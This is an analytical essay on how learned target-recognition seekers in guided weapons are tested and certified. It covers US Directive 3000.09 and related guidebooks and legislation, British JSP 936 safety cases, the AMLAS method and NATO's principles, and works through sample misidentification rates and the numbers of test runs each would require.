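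A guided bomb destroys its own recorder on impact. Crews can send some data back over the datalink before then, but most observations will have to come from seekers that aircraft carry and bring home. Squadrons could run a candidate network in the background on those flights, with no influence on the weapon, and store every case in which it disagrees with the version in service. If the seeker's computer can't run both networks, testers can replay the recordings on the ground. Each record needs the version number of the network that produced it, or nobody can tell whether a sudden run of false tank detections came from new terrain or from a recent update.

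## United States guidance and rules

Directive 3000.09, which contains the retesting clauses, is binding. The Pentagon's guidebooks on testing AI are much more detailed, but programme offices don't have to follow them.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it contributes on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Every part of the Department of Defense | General rules for testing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and senior review of some |
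| Instruction and manuals on operational testing (2024) | Every part of the Department of Defense | Who approves test plans, and how testers validate simulations |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | National security agencies | An order to update the directive, and a general demand for rigorous testing |
| Two developmental testing guidebooks (2025) | Nobody | Methods for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems |
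| National Academies' study for the Air Force (2023) | Nobody | Findings and recommendations |

None of these documents binds the company that makes the seeker. The company's obligations come from its contract, but the programme office can make a guidebook's advice compulsory by writing it into that contract. The White House memorandum also states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

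### The testing rules in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense applies the directive's testing rules to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, regardless of a programme's purchasing route or whether DOT&E oversees it. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it excludes an unarmed drone whose network proposes targets for other weapons, even though the drone's mistakes can also kill people.

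The first rule requires a weapon to work as expected in realistic operational environments. The wind measurements that SADARM's crews had in 1997 were not realistic.

Second, it must work against "adaptive adversaries" who use realistic countermeasures. A fixed list of decoys and smoke doesn't test this, because an adaptive opponent changes its methods after seeing what works. Testers could let an opposing team study the results of each round and prepare the vehicles for the next. They should report those rounds separately. Suppose a seeker detects 90 percent of 200 ordinary tanks and 40 percent of 50 tanks that the opposing team has prepared. The combined score of 80 percent would understate its performance against ordinary tanks and overstate its performance against an enemy that had learned the same methods.

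The third rule requires senior reviewers to check, before formal development, that the test plans will establish the weapon's reliability and effectiveness "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

The directive defines failure broadly, including human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield as well as faulty software. Under this definition, a seeker that works exactly as designed but attacks a decoy has failed, as has a weapon whose crew loads the wrong keys.

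### A proportionate standard without a number

The directive doesn't specify how often a seeker may attack the wrong vehicle, so a programme office has to turn the phrase "consistent with the potential consequences" into a figure. Suppose it accepts one expected death for every 1,000 civilian vehicles that the seeker encounters, and that each wrongful attack kills everyone on board. For lorries with only a driver, the permitted misidentification rate is 0.1 percent, which takes 2,995 runs without a misidentification to demonstrate. For buses with 20 people on board, the rate is 0.005 percent, which takes about 59,900. Another office could accept ten times as many deaths and need a tenth of the runs, and both could claim to have followed the directive.

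There are good reasons not to set one numerical limit for all weapons. A torpedo in the open ocean and a bomb over farmland encounter very different numbers of civilians, so a limit that suits one would be pointless or impossible to meet for the other. Publishing a limit could also help an opponent estimate how well a seeker works. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the update, as saying that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and "lays out requirements".

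The directive could require each programme to declare its own misidentification limit without setting one for all of them. It already makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The same official oversees the writing of concrete, testable requirements for the non-AI elements. For the AI elements, the testable requirements must implement the department's ethical principles for AI, such as reliability and traceability. A misidentification limit for a network could come under reliability, but no clause specifically requires one.

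One binding clause is easier to meet with a rule-based seeker than with a learned one. It requires weapons to have appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". An engineer whose seeker scores the band along a vehicle's side can explain each answer, but one who trains a neural network can only let an auditor inspect the images and training records. The word "appropriate" leaves officials room to accept those records in place of explanations. If they read the clause strictly, few neural networks that work on images would pass.

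### Who reviews the weapon

In the senior review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve formal development. The approvers before fielding are the same, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

DOT&E has a seat on the working group that supports the reviewing officials but is not one of them. The officials must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy action, but they don't have to verify that it met any particular score.

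The directive also requires purchasing rules to make programmes record why a weapon does not need senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Auditors could use these records to find seekers that programmes call semi-autonomous because a crew selects the targets, and then check whether crews do select them.

### What the two guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is for the government teams that plan developmental tests. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that testers cannot easily generalise from the tests they run. Frequent changes by developers add to the difficulty.

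The guidebook covers tests of data sets, the models trained on them and the systems that contain the models. For a seeker, testers would first check whether the images include enough kinds of lorry on enough kinds of ground. They would then measure how often the network misidentifies lorries it has not seen, and finally test whether the whole bomb hits the right vehicle. Faults found in the data set are the cheapest to correct because no aircraft has to fly.

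Most of the metrics are familiar. The guidebook shows a classifier's performance in a confusion matrix, but a programme still has to choose the classes.

It also recommends that testers help write the requirements and consider whether a viable test programme could check each one, as well as whether it is testable in principle. A limit of 0.01 percent on misidentified lorries is testable in principle, but the 29,956 clean runs it requires would take about 6,500 hours at the pace of SDB II's captive flights, more than 13 times the hours that programme flew. A tester who points this out before the contract is signed can propose a limit that the programme can check, perhaps combined with a smaller search area.

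Early involvement makes testers less independent, though. Testers who spend two years helping developers improve a network will have shown them most of the test conditions, so the programme would still need a second team to run a sealed test at the end.

The guidebook's main recommendations also include formal methods, the mathematical proofs described earlier. These are likely to help more with a seeker's hand-written parts than with its classifier.

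The guidebook also includes a design for runtime assurance, in which a simpler program takes over when the complex one leaves safe limits. This goes further than a monitor that can only veto the classifier. On an aircraft, the simpler program might level the wings and climb. A bomb cannot climb away, so its fallback has to be something like steering to an empty field or disarming itself.

The department's other 2025 guidebook, on autonomous systems, covers adversarial testing, in which a team looks for conditions that make the system fail. This finds faults faster than random sampling, but the results cannot go into the formula for clean runs because the team chose the hardest cases. If the team finds 12 failures in 100 attempts, the seeker's error rate in ordinary use could still be far below 12 percent.

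Task-based certification, also in that guidebook, means approving a system for one task at a time, much as an air force clears a pilot for daytime flying before night flying. Suppose a seeker has to recognise stationary and moving tanks, each in open country and in woodland, which makes four tasks. Showing that it meets a 1 percent misidentification limit on each task takes 1,196 runs without a misidentification, four times as many as a single test that mixes the tasks. But the force can field the weapon for stationary tanks in open country after the first 299, and a poor result in woodland is not averaged with good results elsewhere. Crews must be able to recognise the boundaries between tasks. They can tell whether they are over a forest, but not whether the lorries below carry a type of load that was missing from the training data.

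The guidebooks are advisory and leave the decisive choices to each programme, including the acceptable error rate, the confidence required, the amount of data and how to weigh a good simulation score against a poor live one. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems also leaves fuller treatment of safety engineering, and of checking and accrediting data and models, to later editions.

### From the Air Force study to the guidebooks

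The National Academies' criticisms of Air Force testing describe the service as it was in 2023. The Department of Defense guidebook is similarly critical of the rigid handover from developmental to operational testing. It describes testing as a continuum and moves away from "an event-based, serial approach".

Under the guidebook's approach, operational testers could join a seeker's early captive flights, where they might notice that crews load keys incorrectly or that planners' traffic estimates are out of date. SDB II's operational testers found such problems only after developers had finished most of their work. The guidebook is not binding, so it cannot require this early involvement. Continuous testing also needs testers throughout a weapon's life, and DOT&E lost staff in 2025, the year the Pentagon published the guidebooks.

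### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum uses the title Secretary of War because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department now also goes by Department of War.

By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive or of how one would change testing. The Pentagon may have completed a revision without releasing it, though it did release the 2023 version, which is still the latest public text.

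*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it revokes certain Biden restrictions. The White House text orders agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also orders "rigorous" testing, but does not specify which existing tests, if any, are unnecessary barriers.

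All AI that the agencies use must be robust, which the memorandum defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition would be very demanding if the new directive adopted it. The department's own principles, which the 2023 directive repeats, call for testing an AI capability within its defined uses. Shaya's radar network, which was far less accurate in new scenes, would fall far short of the memorandum's definition. No finite test could prove that a network meets it, because there is no limit to the conditions outside the intended ones. A workable version would name particular departures from those conditions, such as a new season or a radar angle 15 degrees outside the tested range, and set a minimum score for each.

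The Secretary, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence also had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The White House reviews these methods before publication, and some may remain classified. The memorandum also suggests an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it. A shared range with varied vehicles and terrain would help seeker programmes, because each now has to find its own test vehicles.

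NOTUS reported that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, though it does have general rules for AI testing. Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. That would close the gap for the unarmed drone that proposes targets, because its software would have to meet the weapon testing rules.

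### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also causes deaths. According to the White House memorandum, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors continued to field autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It adds that AI can make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians, so a slow approval process would keep less accurate weapons in use. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

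The argument is strong for counter-drone weapons, which protect people under attack and mostly shoot at small objects in the air. It is weaker for a seeker that searches farmland for tanks, because the risk of a hurried approval falls mostly on civilians and friendly troops, and the force usually has another weapon to use in the meantime.

A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a goal for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's approved mission is to help the forces build unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply, "winning the cost exchange".

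The objection that testing costs too much is much weaker for cheap weapons. Showing a 0.1 percent error rate takes 2,995 releases, which would cost about $1.1 billion with SDB II bombs but about $6 million with drones at an assumed $2,000 each. A drone that flies past a lorry without attacking can also be reused. With drones, the time needed to find enough different vehicles and places would be a greater obstacle than price, but more test sites would shorten it without lowering the standard.

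### Questions and a bill in Congress

In a letter of 12 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), the senator asked Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions and requested answers within two weeks. The questions cover friendly fire, harm to civilians in countries that host American forces, briefings for allies, and staff for reducing civilian harm. The senator doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze how the changes might increase the risks.

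One of his questions, which bears directly on how to test a seeker, was how the Pentagon would prevent foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". An adversary might use such manipulation to turn a host country against American bases. Tests of countermeasures usually assume that the enemy wants to hide its tanks, so testers measure whether the detection rate falls. An enemy that wanted to cause friendly fire or civilian harm would try to raise the misidentification rate. Testers would then also need an opposing team trying to fool the seeker in runs past lorries and friendly vehicles, because a score from ordinary traffic would not measure the effect of deliberate deception.

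The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June, would put much of the directive into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change those rules without Congress. Its testing clauses repeat the directive almost word for word, including the requirements for realistic environments, adaptive adversaries and a standard that depends on the consequences. Like the directive, the bill sets no numerical error limit.

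Several details would matter for seekers:

- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would do both reviews, consulting the Vice Chairman only on the second, and the first would come before prototyping.
- A verification would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant", a term the bill doesn't define.
- The list of exemptions does not include semi-autonomous weapons, and the review covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons. A learned seeker in a bomb whose crew selects the target would therefore apparently need the review that it now avoids.
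- The Secretary could exempt a weapon that no operator monitors continuously, after finding it safer and more reliable than reviewed alternatives under continuous supervision. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object.

The last exemption would require a comparison, which could help show whether a neural network can replace a rule-based seeker. Testers could fly both past the same lorries, with an operator supervising the rule-based one. But the bill's testing clause covers only systems subject to its general policy, and exempt weapons are not. As drafted, the bill would no longer require DOT&E to ensure proper testing of a weapon that won the comparison, though the Pentagon's own rules could still require tests.

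Under the 2023 directive, DOT&E evaluates the autonomous weapons on its oversight list. The bill would make it responsible for every system the bill covers. The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the bill in its draft of the annual defence act in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would have cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds. If Congress adopted both, DOT&E would have to check many more weapons with a third of its funding, and test reports would probably be approved without anyone reading them closely.

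The committee's draft would also add a requirement that weapons record the data and logic behind each target selection. A rule-based seeker can record the measured temperature difference and the threshold. A network can record the image, its scores and its version number, which would let investigators replay the decision but not explain it. The draft would also create a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An attack that a crew aborted to spare a lorry would count as a near miss. Over some years, such reports could give armed forces a little of the service experience that airlines have.

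### The evidence an imagined seeker would need

A hypothetical glide bomb uses a learned classifier to search one square kilometre of farmland for tanks and attacks any it finds, with no operator watching. The area contains an average of 0.5 civilian vehicles, and the force accepts 0.01 wrongful declarations per attack, so the seeker may misidentify at most 2 percent of the civilian vehicles it encounters. Because the bomb selects its own targets, it needs senior review. The programme would have to produce roughly the following.

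| Evidence | Source of the demand |
|---|---|
| A description of the permitted targets, area and search time, with tests showing that the bomb stops if it cannot keep to them | Directive |
| An estimate of the risk to civilian vehicles, with the traffic data behind it | Directive, which requires the design to account for risks to non-targets |
| Records of where each training image came from and who labelled it | Directive in general terms, guidebooks in detail |
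| At least 149 independent passes over civilian vehicles without a misidentification, in places missing from the training data | Directive requires realistic tests, and the programme chooses the number |
| Detection scores for each type of target and terrain | The programme's own requirements |
| Separate results against an opposing team that changes its methods between rounds | Directive |
| Tests of the seeker's resistance to cyberattack | Directive |
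| A demonstration that developers can retrain the network quickly | Directive |
| Evidence that crews understand what the seeker cannot do | Directive |
| A legal review before development and another before fielding | Directive |
| A plan to watch for changes in terrain, traffic and enemy vehicles after fielding | Directive |

If a crew instead selected a specific tank formation, the same bomb could count as semi-autonomous. It would then not need the senior review, but would still need the tests and a legal review.

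A rule-based seeker would need nearly the same list, but with a table tracing each requirement to code in place of the image records. Its engineers could use their knowledge of the rule to justify fewer test runs. The directive makes no allowance for that knowledge, and it does not require extra runs from the network's developers, who lack it.

A programme could also fill in every row with weak evidence. Twenty error-free passes in realistic conditions would satisfy the wording of the rule on realistic tests, but are consistent with a misidentification rate of up to 14 percent, seven times what this force accepts. Reviewers could prevent this by asking, before testing starts, for the permitted error rate, the confidence level, and the mix of vehicles and places to which they apply.

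They could also use the directive's requirement for an "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", for example by having the network's developers predict its misidentifications before each round of captive flights and putting the score of those predictions in the file.

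## United Kingdom and NATO guidance

British practice requires developers to explain in writing how the evidence justifies using a weapon. Under the American list, reviewers have to work this out for themselves, even when the evidence for every item is strong. The written explanation is called an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is that the system is safe, engineers usually call it a safety case.

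### A short case for the imagined glide bomb

Suppose the developers of the imagined glide bomb want to show that, in one valley of farmland, its learned seeker misidentifies civilian lorries rarely enough to be acceptable. As before, the bomb searches one square kilometre, meets an average of 0.5 civilian vehicles (here all lorries) and may make at most 0.01 wrongful declarations per attack. No single test can check that claim, so the developers divide it into smaller claims that together imply it.

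| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A misidentification rate of 2 percent is low enough | Traffic survey of the valley, and the force's limit of 0.01 | Traffic may change in wartime |
| The seeker misidentifies at most 2 percent of lorries like those in the test | 149 independent captive runs past lorries without a mistake | A seeker just over the limit passes one time in 20 |
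| The lorries and places in the test are a fair sample of those in the valley | Photographs of the valley's traffic, compared with the test vehicles | Lorries and loads that nobody photographed |
| The bomb contains the same network that the testers flew | Version records, and recordings replayed through the bomb's own computer | A mistake in the records |
| The bomb searches only the valley | Tests of its boundary and navigation | Loss of satellite navigation |

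The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the test sample is representative. Suppose one in ten wartime lorries carries a family's furniture under a tarpaulin, which no test lorry did, and the network mistakes 30 percent of these for tanks. If it mistakes 1 percent of the others, its overall error rate is 3.9 percent, almost twice the limit. The 149 error-free runs would still be genuine, but another thousand runs past the same kinds of lorry would not reveal the problem.

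The case also shows where to spend money. Suppose a reviewer is 97 percent sure of each of the other four claims but only 70 percent sure of the fair-sample claim. She can be at most 70 percent sure that all five are true, and only 58 percent sure if no two of the claims can be false together. More test runs cannot raise her confidence above 70 percent, but a better survey of wartime traffic could.

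The developer of a rule-based seeker would need the same five claims. But an engineer whose rule scores the band along a vehicle's side can name the lorries most likely to fool it, such as those with long side skirts, and make sure the test includes them.

### How British defence uses safety cases

British engineers commonly define a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for using a weapon in a valley therefore does not cover using it in a town. The Ministry of Defence's standard for system safety is Defence Standard 00-056, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers software, including machine learning.

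The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), usually known as Joint Service Publication 936 or JSP 936, sets the ministry's rules for AI. It requires teams to analyse the safety risks specific to AI and include them in the wider safety case. The safety case for a seeker would therefore cover the network's mistakes as well as the bomb's fuse and release gear.

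A long, tidy safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard behind the fire. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held. A programme office that has already paid for a neural-network seeker could make the same mistake. One remedy is to have a separate team write the opposing case, that the seeker will attack lorries too often, and to give the decision-maker both.

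### What JSP 936 requires

In JSP 936, "must" marks requirements for Ministry of Defence staff and "should" marks recommended practice. The document explicitly covers software that detects and recognises objects. Its description of AI is broad enough to include some hand-written expert systems, so it might also cover a rule-based seeker. The Pentagon's guidebook, by contrast, treats programs that follow human-written rules as ordinary software.

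The document's "must" requirements allow some flexibility. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply are expected to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Teams may also adapt requirements that don't suit their system if they assess and manage the extra risk.

Before adopting AI for a component with a major risk or worse, a team should record why it prefers AI to existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level. If the AI is so hard to assure that the risk is too high, the team must not use it. A programme office would therefore have to compare a learned seeker with a rule-based one in writing before buying the learned seeker, whereas American policy treats that choice as an engineering decision.

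The ministry does not prescribe a development cycle. Because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a network, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. For example, a requirement to spare civilian lorries might lead to a data requirement for images of every common lorry type on every common kind of ground. A reviewer could then see if the developers had photographed canvas-covered lorries only on roads. The team must also analyse hazards that the AI introduces, including faults in the data, such as a batch of lorries mislabelled as tanks.

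Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance can mean including more of a rare class than the seeker will encounter, so that the network learns to recognise it. Teams must keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification by a separate team. They should collect the verification data separately "where possible", which permits a team to divide one collection into three. In that case, the document recommends checking that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. This is sensible for training, but it also means that the verification images will resemble the training images. Shaya's radar network did well on images that resembled its training data but badly on new scenes.

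Testing must cover the full range of conditions the AI is designed for, including its limits and realistic unusual cases. Teams must also demonstrate that the AI behaves safely on inputs outside that range. A seeker designed for summer farmland, for example, might respond safely to snow by attacking nothing. After retraining, teams must test old behaviour as well as new. The document suggests several measures as evidence of sufficient testing. One is structural coverage of the model, but research on neuron coverage gives little reason to trust it. Once the AI is in service, its users must monitor its performance and surroundings.

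The clause closest to a pass mark requires clear performance targets for the operating context, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces an existing approach, teams must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. If they are, showing that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to the old one may be enough.

The word "globally" suggests an overall comparison, which can hide worse performance in some conditions. Suppose a rule-based seeker misidentifies 1 percent of lorries in open country and 5 percent in woodland, while a learned one misidentifies 2 percent and 3 percent. If lorries are equally common in both, the learned seeker is better overall, at 2.5 percent against 3 percent. If nine lorries in ten are in open country, the learned seeker is worse overall, at 2.1 percent against 1.4 percent. The comparison also requires a figure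 for the old seeker, which may not exist. The public requirement for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, for example, specified kills per pass but no misidentification rate.

### Who accepts the risk

Under JSP 936, the people who own a risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. A team rates the ethical risk of its project by impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve it. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, and in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and lesser risks are handled by the service or organisation concerned. AI in weapons merits "special attention", and the riskiest projects must also go to the ministry's AI policy unit.

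The rating is based on the risk that remains when controls work as intended. A team could therefore lower the rating by counting on an exclusion zone and an abort link. If the link later proves unreliable, the official who approved the seeker may have been too junior for the actual risk. Reviewers could guard against this by also asking for the rating without the controls.

Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a responsible AI senior officer, who ensures that it has suitable processes for managing AI risks. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first public report on these officers' work, lists 17 organisations that had nominated one, including the Army, Navy and Air Force. The officers do not test or certify systems, and the report gives no test results. It describes the ministry's implementation as at a "formative stage", and every organisation's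 statement identified the shortage of qualified staff as the main challenge. The shortage is serious because certification relies on written arguments, and recognising a poor argument about radar images requires expertise.

### Guidance behind the rules

Part 2 of JSP 936 was to contain the detailed guidance, including the framework for rating risks. *The UK's AI Principles*, a page on a military ethics website, recommends the five-question primer in Appendix A of Part 2 as a starting point for teams considering their own projects. According to *Supporting Resources*, on the same site, Part 2 was not available to the general public, though that might change. Without it, outsiders cannot check what would make misidentifying a bus a "severe" risk instead of a "major" one.

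Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, published a short introduction to assuring AI and autonomous systems in 2021 as one of its "biscuit books". It predates the ministry's AI rules and is now mostly of historical interest, although the 2025 report still recommends it as an overview.

The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook* (2026) is more practical. *AI and Defence*, an article by Whittaker for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates for model cards, which are short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and for system cards, which do the same for the whole system. A model card for a seeker's network could state that all the training images were taken in summer and that none showed a lorry with a crane. The handbook also sets out the evidence that teams need at each stage and whom to tell about problems. Its section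 on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

Faster purchasing will leave less time for this process. Since April 2026 the ministry has sent software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment through a three-month fast lane, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). If all the evidence for a seeker update had to be collected in that time, 299 runs at SDB II's pace would fit easily, but 2,995 would take about seven hours of seeker time every day for three months.

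### AMLAS, step by step

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. It divides the work into six stages with 17 activities. Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

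1. **Scope.** Safety engineers decide which of the bomb's safety requirements depend on the network, for example that the bomb must not attack civilian lorries in the valley. They take account of anything else that could catch a mistake, such as a length check or an operator, and of automation bias in that operator.
2. **Requirements.** Developers turn this into something they can measure, such as "misidentify at most 2 percent of lorries", and add requirements for robustness, such as the same limit at every radar angle from 15 to 45 degrees. Experts review whether these figures still express the original intent.
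3. **Data.** Developers specify and collect the images, and explain any gaps. A separate team gathers verification images that are meant to break the model, and hides them from the developers.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate networks, test them on a second set of images and record why they chose one.
5. **Verification.** An independent team checks every requirement by testing, mathematical proof or both.
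6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the bomb, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, and arrange for it to notice and withstand the network's errors.

The team may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure at any point. For example, if the seeker fails on lorries in woodland during verification, the developers may need new images or have to remove woodland from the permitted area.

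The data stage has the same aim as aviation's W-shaped process and uses the same four properties as JSP 936. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate completeness with a network that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of concealment, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most real data sets cannot be complete, so they ask developers to identify the missing combinations and argue why each gap does not matter. For the glide bomb, developers might argue that the valley has no snow in summer. Saying that they had no lorry of a particular type would explain a gap but not show that it does not matter.

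Some methods in the deployment stage would work less well for a seeker than for a car. In one example, a car's pedestrian detector is required to be 80 percent accurate but cannot achieve that on every frame, so the car takes the majority answer from a series of frames. If the detector had an 80 percent chance of being right on each of five frames and its errors were independent, the majority would be right 94 percent of the time. But a seeker that mistakes a lorry for a tank because of its canvas cover will probably do so in all five frames, so the vote would not correct the error.

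The method is voluntary, and applying it takes a lot of work even for a small system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a complete worked example for a network that detects pedestrians and triggers a car's emergency brake, tested in a simulator under deliberately narrow conditions. The method calls for 34 items of evidence. A weapon programme would need at least as many, and would also have to account for opponents who change their vehicles to invalidate the safety argument.

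### NATO's principles and its missing standard

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle calls for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, but sets no threshold.

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert, to turn the principles into practical tools. *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023) reports that the board began work in February 2023 on a certification standard due by the end of that year. JSP 936 described the standard as still in development in November 2024, and there was no public sign of a finished version by early December 2026.

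NATO describes the standard as a "process standard", so even when finished it would certify how an organisation develops AI and would not qualify a seeker. Two companies could both earn the certificate by keeping good records and using independent testers, even if one's seeker misidentified 0.1 percent of lorries and the other's 5 percent. NATO's own bodies would have to comply once the board issued the standard, but member states could choose whether to use it. Members own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, so few seekers would have to meet it.

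The Pentagon also helped NATO adapt an American checklist for responsible AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* quotes the official in charge, Matthew Johnson, as hoping that allies with similar processes might accept each other's certificates without repeating the work. NATO's version is not public. For a seeker, sharing the test recordings would be more useful than sharing the certificate. An American qualification based on desert flights would be weak evidence of how the seeker performs against lorries in an Estonian forest, but Estonian testers could use the recordings to see which conditions they still needed to test in flight.

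NATO's more recent publications deal with testing only indirectly. In the official summary of its revised AI strategy, from July 2024, NATO acknowledges that it needs to better understand what skilled testers and certification services are available. The full strategy was not public at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). NATO's data quality framework (2025) lists seven dimensions with measurable indicators, including accuracy, completeness and uniqueness. A uniqueness check could reveal duplicate images in the training and test sets. But no dimension covers whether data represent the conditions of use, the weakest point in the glide bomb's case. In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, from an air power research centre in Germany that serves NATO, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) wrote for commanders who use AI, not for people who build or certify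 it.

| Text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| JSP 936, Part 1 | Staff of the UK Ministry of Defence; suppliers only through their contracts |
| Defence Standards 00-055 and 00-056 | Suppliers whose contracts include them |
| Defence AI Centre's handbook, Dstl's guide and AMLAS | Nobody |
| NATO's six principles | A political commitment by all members, without an enforcement procedure |
| NATO's certification standard, if the board issues it | NATO's own bodies; voluntary for members |
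| JAPCC's handbook | Nobody |

### Arguments and test results

The United States and Britain both test weapons and ask for reasons, but US qualification mainly produces results measured against thresholds, which an independent office, DOT&E, reports to Congress. In Britain, the main product is an argument that a named person inside the ministry accepts. JSP 936 has no equivalent of DOT&E's reports on individual weapons.

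The British safety case suits neural networks better than an American table of results in one respect. It has a place for explaining why the test targets resemble those the weapon will meet in use, so a reviewer can see if that explanation is missing. A table can list 149 clean runs against lorries without any such explanation. Leaving it out did less harm for rule-based seekers, because much of it comes from physics that every tester knows.

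However, arguments are easier to exaggerate than test results. In the earlier Bayesian example, developers would need 153 fewer clean runs if a persuasive account of the training data raised an assessor's initial confidence from 50 to 80 percent, whether or not the account justified the increase. The US practice of setting the threshold and the number of runs in advance protects against this, as long as the office that checks them has enough staff.

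The two approaches could be combined fairly easily. A British risk owner could refuse to read the argument until the system had met the threshold on a sealed test, and American reviewers could ask for a one-page case with its weakest point marked.

Neither the American directive nor the British rulebook sets a pass mark for a classifier. The directive requires a standard that suits the consequences of a mistake, and the rulebook calls for confidence that matches the risk. AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an external input. Hawkins and colleagues list three possible sources for it: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of people who know the setting. For a learned seeker, the performance of the existing rule-based seeker may be unmeasured or secret, and aviation standards do not yet cover neural networks whose failures could kill. That leaves people who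 know the setting, such as commanders, lawyers and engineers, to choose a figure like 2 percent and take responsibility for it.
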